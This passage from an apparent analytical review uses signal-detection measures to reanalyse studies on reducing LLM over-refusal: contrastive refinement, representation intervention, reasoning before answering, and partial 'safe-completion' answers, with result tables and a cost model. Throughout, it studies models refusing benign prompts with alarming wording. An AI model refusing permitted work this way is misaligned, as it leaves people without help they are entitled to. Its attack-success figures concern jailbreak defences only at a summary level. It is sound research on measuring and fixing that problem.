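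Results on six other benchmarks fit a pure threshold shift well. After distillation, c moved towards acting for all 23 combinations of model and benchmark, and the AUC stayed within .02 of its previous value where the researchers could measure it. Accuracy rose by up to six percentage points where a model had started too reluctant to act. Where a model had started too ready to act, accuracy usually barely changed or fell by up to four points, though in one case it fell by about ten.

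Training on correct answers raised sensitivity in all four models and brought the criterion, τ, close to zero. Part of the fall in τ is automatic, because τ behaves like c divided by d', which shrinks as sensitivity grows. If d' had grown in proportion to a and nothing else had changed, τ would have fallen to between 0.4 and 1.7. It fell further in every model, so the training also moved the criterion beyond this automatic effect. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the other benchmarks, which suggests that the models learned about this kind of question rather than about when to act in general.

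### Pushing harmful and alarming prompts apart

Safety training can cause over-refusal because a lesson about one prompt spreads to similar ones. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe this with the approximation

change in P(refuse x') ∝ K(x', x),

where x is a harmful prompt that the model is learning to refuse, x' is any other prompt, and K measures how similarly the two affect the model's weights in training. They found that K was high between harmful prompts and benign prompts with alarming wording, and that ordinary safety training left it high. Refusals of the two kinds therefore rose together.

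Their repair, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before safety training:

1. Collect 500 harmful prompts and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest.
2. Train the model to give similar activations to two prompts from the same group and different activations to two prompts from different groups, with more force on the pairs it finds hardest. This happens at a layer near the middle of the network, and the later layers stay fixed.
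3. Run ordinary safety training, with 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe replies.

Lu and colleagues presented the method at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. The next table compares models that had only the third step with models that had all three. It uses benign prompts from OR-Bench because XSTest's safe prompts were used in training. The hit rate is the share of 938 harmful prompts that received a safe reply, whether or not that reply was a refusal.

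| Model | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Benign refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 81% | 28% → 17% | 1.17 → 1.83 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% → 94% | 66% → 29% | 1.23 → 2.11 | −1.03 → −0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93% → 91% | 41% → 15% | 1.70 → 2.38 | −0.62 → −0.15 |

A threshold shift alone does not explain any of these results. In the smallest model, both kinds of error became rarer. In the other two, achieving the same drop in benign refusals by raising only the threshold would have cut safe replies to about 75%. The threshold did rise in both, and on a common scale it changed slightly more than discrimination did.

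The extra prompts explain only part of the gain. When Lu and colleagues put the XSTest prompts into ordinary safety training instead, d' rose to 1.72 in Qwen2.5-7B and either hardly changed or fell in the other two models. Contrastive refinement also lowered scores on several knowledge tests, by up to six points in Llama, and a judge model chose the two larger models' replies slightly less often than those of the versions without it.

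An older method that removes a refusal direction from the activations reached almost the same d' in Qwen2.5-7B (2.03), but its replies were worse. The judge preferred them to the ordinary safety-trained model's replies in only 36% of comparisons, versus 46% for contrastive refinement.

### Changing how the model represents harm

Zhang and colleagues started from a similar diagnosis. They trained simple classifiers on three models' activations to separate malicious prompts from ordinary benign ones. The classifiers did this well, but they also labelled benign prompts with alarming wording as malicious. Training a model to refuse malicious prompts would therefore tend to affect how it responds to these benign prompts too.

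Their method, representation intervention, fine-tunes a copy of the model with two goals. One is to erase the old representation of harmful exchanges, by making the copy's activations for a harmful prompt and a harmful answer as unrelated as possible to the original's. The method gives each harmful example a weight proportional to

exp(−similarity/T),

where similarity is the cosine between its activations and the average for over-refused benign prompts, and T sets how much the weights differ. Harmful examples that look most like benign ones count least, so the erasing does less damage to their benign neighbours.

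The other goal is to retain what the model already does well, so the copy's activations must stay close to the original's on ordinary conversations and on refusals. Zhang and colleagues put the beginning of a harmful answer before each refusal, so that the model learns to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. Training starts with all the emphasis on erasing and gradually shifts some of it to retaining.

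In the next table, the hit rate is the share of attack prompts that failed to produce harmful output, averaged over two groups of attacks. The false-alarm rate is averaged over three sets of benign prompts.

| Model | Attacks failed | Benign refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.9% → 87.8% | 13.5% → 21.0% | 1.20 → 1.97 | 0.50 → −0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.3% → 91.4% | 40.3% → 25.4% | 1.34 → 2.03 | −0.42 → −0.35 |
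| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9% → 82.9% | 15.1% → 14.8% | 1.94 → 2.00 | 0.06 → 0.05 |

Both error rates fell in Llama, which a threshold shift alone could not achieve. Mistral's benign refusals rose, but lowering the threshold enough to cause the same rise would have stopped only about 65% of attacks. Mistral's discrimination therefore improved, and its refusal threshold also fell. The method barely helped Qwen.

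These values are approximate because an attack can fail when the model gives a confused reply or lacks the knowledge to help. The training also used 1,000 benign prompts from OR-Bench, one of the three test sets, but the gain extended beyond that source. Llama's benign refusals also fell on FalseReject, from 44% to 25%, though they rose slightly on the third set, from 11% to 12%.

In the same experiment, another defence, RB, stopped 94.5% of attacks on Llama, more than representation intervention did. But it also made the model refuse 76% of the benign prompts, which gives a d' of 0.90, lower than the original model's. A developer who tested only attacks would have chosen RB, even though it made discrimination worse.

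### Reasoning before answering

A model that thinks before it replies might notice that "kill a Python process" is harmless. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five safety-trained models on XSTest, once prompted to answer directly and once prompted to reason first. Some models gave no harmful answers, so d' and c below use the log-linear correction.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Benign refused | d' | c |
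|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0% → 1% | 52% → 46% | 2.76 → 2.34 | −1.43 → −1.07 |
| Gemma-7B | 2% → 1% | 48% → 32% | 2.06 → 2.71 | −0.98 → −0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 6% | 3.80 → 3.78 | −0.91 → −0.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% → 1% | 14% → 6% | 3.88 → 3.78 | −0.87 → −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% → 1% | 13% → 7% | 3.13 → 3.70 | −0.44 → −0.39 |

Si and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces false refusals while preserving safety. In Llama-2 and Llama-3, a higher threshold explains the whole improvement. Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1 seem to discriminate better, but one percentage point on 200 harmful prompts is only two answers. The harmful prompts were too easy to show how reasoning affects discrimination.

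The same problem affects their main experiment, in which they added explanations to the refusals used for safety training. With explanations written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B refused 4% of XSTest's safe prompts instead of 36%, and its rate of harmful answers was 0% in both versions. This may be a large gain in discrimination, but a threshold shift alone could also explain it. If the original model would have answered only one harmful prompt in 10,000, a threshold shift of this size would have produced about two harmful answers in 200 prompts, so a result of zero or one would not be surprising.

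Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared four reasoning models with thinking switched on and off, using 2,500 harder harmful prompts and 2,885 benign ones. They took the majority decision over 32 replies to each prompt. Between 70% and 97% of the decisions stayed the same. Where decisions changed, thinking tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4 comply more with both harmful and benign prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B refuse more. No model improved on both kinds of prompt, so Ri and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly moves models along the trade-off.

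However, a repair can raise d' without reducing both kinds of error. In Lu and colleagues' results, Llama-3-8B gave slightly more unsafe answers after the repair, even though its d' rose by 0.67. The direction of the changes is strong evidence of a threshold shift, but determining whether discrimination also improved requires the refusal rates.

Ri and colleagues also found that the model makes most decisions early. A simple classifier that read the activations at the first token of the thinking predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUC of .84 to .95 within each kind of prompt. When they kept the first 20% of the thinking and let the model continue in different ways, it nearly always reached the same decision, so the rest of the thinking had little chance to improve it.

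A model's training data may matter more than whether it reasons before answering. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of safety-trained models produced small, mixed changes. Models trained on explanations of why requests were harmful, without the refusals themselves, answered many more harmless prompts and still rarely complied with harmful ones. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), expanding a set of reasoning examples from 500 to 3,000 nearly eliminated over-refusal with little effect on other capabilities. The researchers attribute this to better discrimination.

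Training models to reason can also lower the refusal threshold without improving discrimination. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), models trained with one such method, R2D, refused many more harmful requests but also many more benign ones. *FalseReject* (2025) reports a more promising result. Reasoning models became much safer when its examples were added to their training, and they still answered nearly all the benign test prompts.

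### Partial answers instead of a choice between two

OpenAI's safe-completion training focuses on whether the reply is safe, which helps when a request is ambiguous. A student and an arsonist might ask the same question about flammable materials. The model can explain the general chemistry and fire safety to both while leaving out details that would help someone start a fire.

In terms of the cost model, a partial answer is a third option with smaller losses on both sides. Suppose that it costs 0.3 when the request is benign, because the user gets less than they wanted, and 2 when the request is harmful. A full answer to a harmful request still costs 50, and refusing a benign one still costs 1. If q is the chance that a request is harmful, the average costs are

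full answer: 50q

partial answer: 2q + 0.3(1 − q)

refusal: 1 − q.

A full answer is best when q is below about 0.6%, a partial answer is best between about 0.6% and 26%, and a refusal is best above that. If the model could only answer fully or refuse, it would have refused whenever q was above 2%.

The model therefore has two thresholds where it used to have one. With a d' of 2.56 and 1% of requests harmful, they lie at −0.19 and 1.38. The outcomes are:

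| Requests | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 86.3% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Harmful | 7% | 47% | 46% |

The total loss from errors per 10,000 requests falls from 1,380 to about 880, and the harm from answering harmful requests falls from about 780 to 450, although the model discriminates no better than before. This kind of repair can therefore reduce both harm and needless refusals without raising d'.

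An evaluator who counted only refusals would see the hit rate drop from 84% to 46% and c rise from 0.27 to 1.38, so the model would look much more permissive even though it did less harm. Recording full answers, partial answers and refusals separately avoids this mistake. It also provides two operating points, one for refusals alone and one for refusals and partial answers together. If both give the same d', that supports the assumption of equal spread.

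The benefit depends on partial answers being as safe as the calculation assumes. If each partial answer to a harmful request carried a loss of 20 instead of 2, the same policy would have a total loss of about 1,730, more than the original choice between answering and refusing. Developers therefore need to check the content of partial answers to harmful requests, and can't count every cautious-sounding reply as a success.
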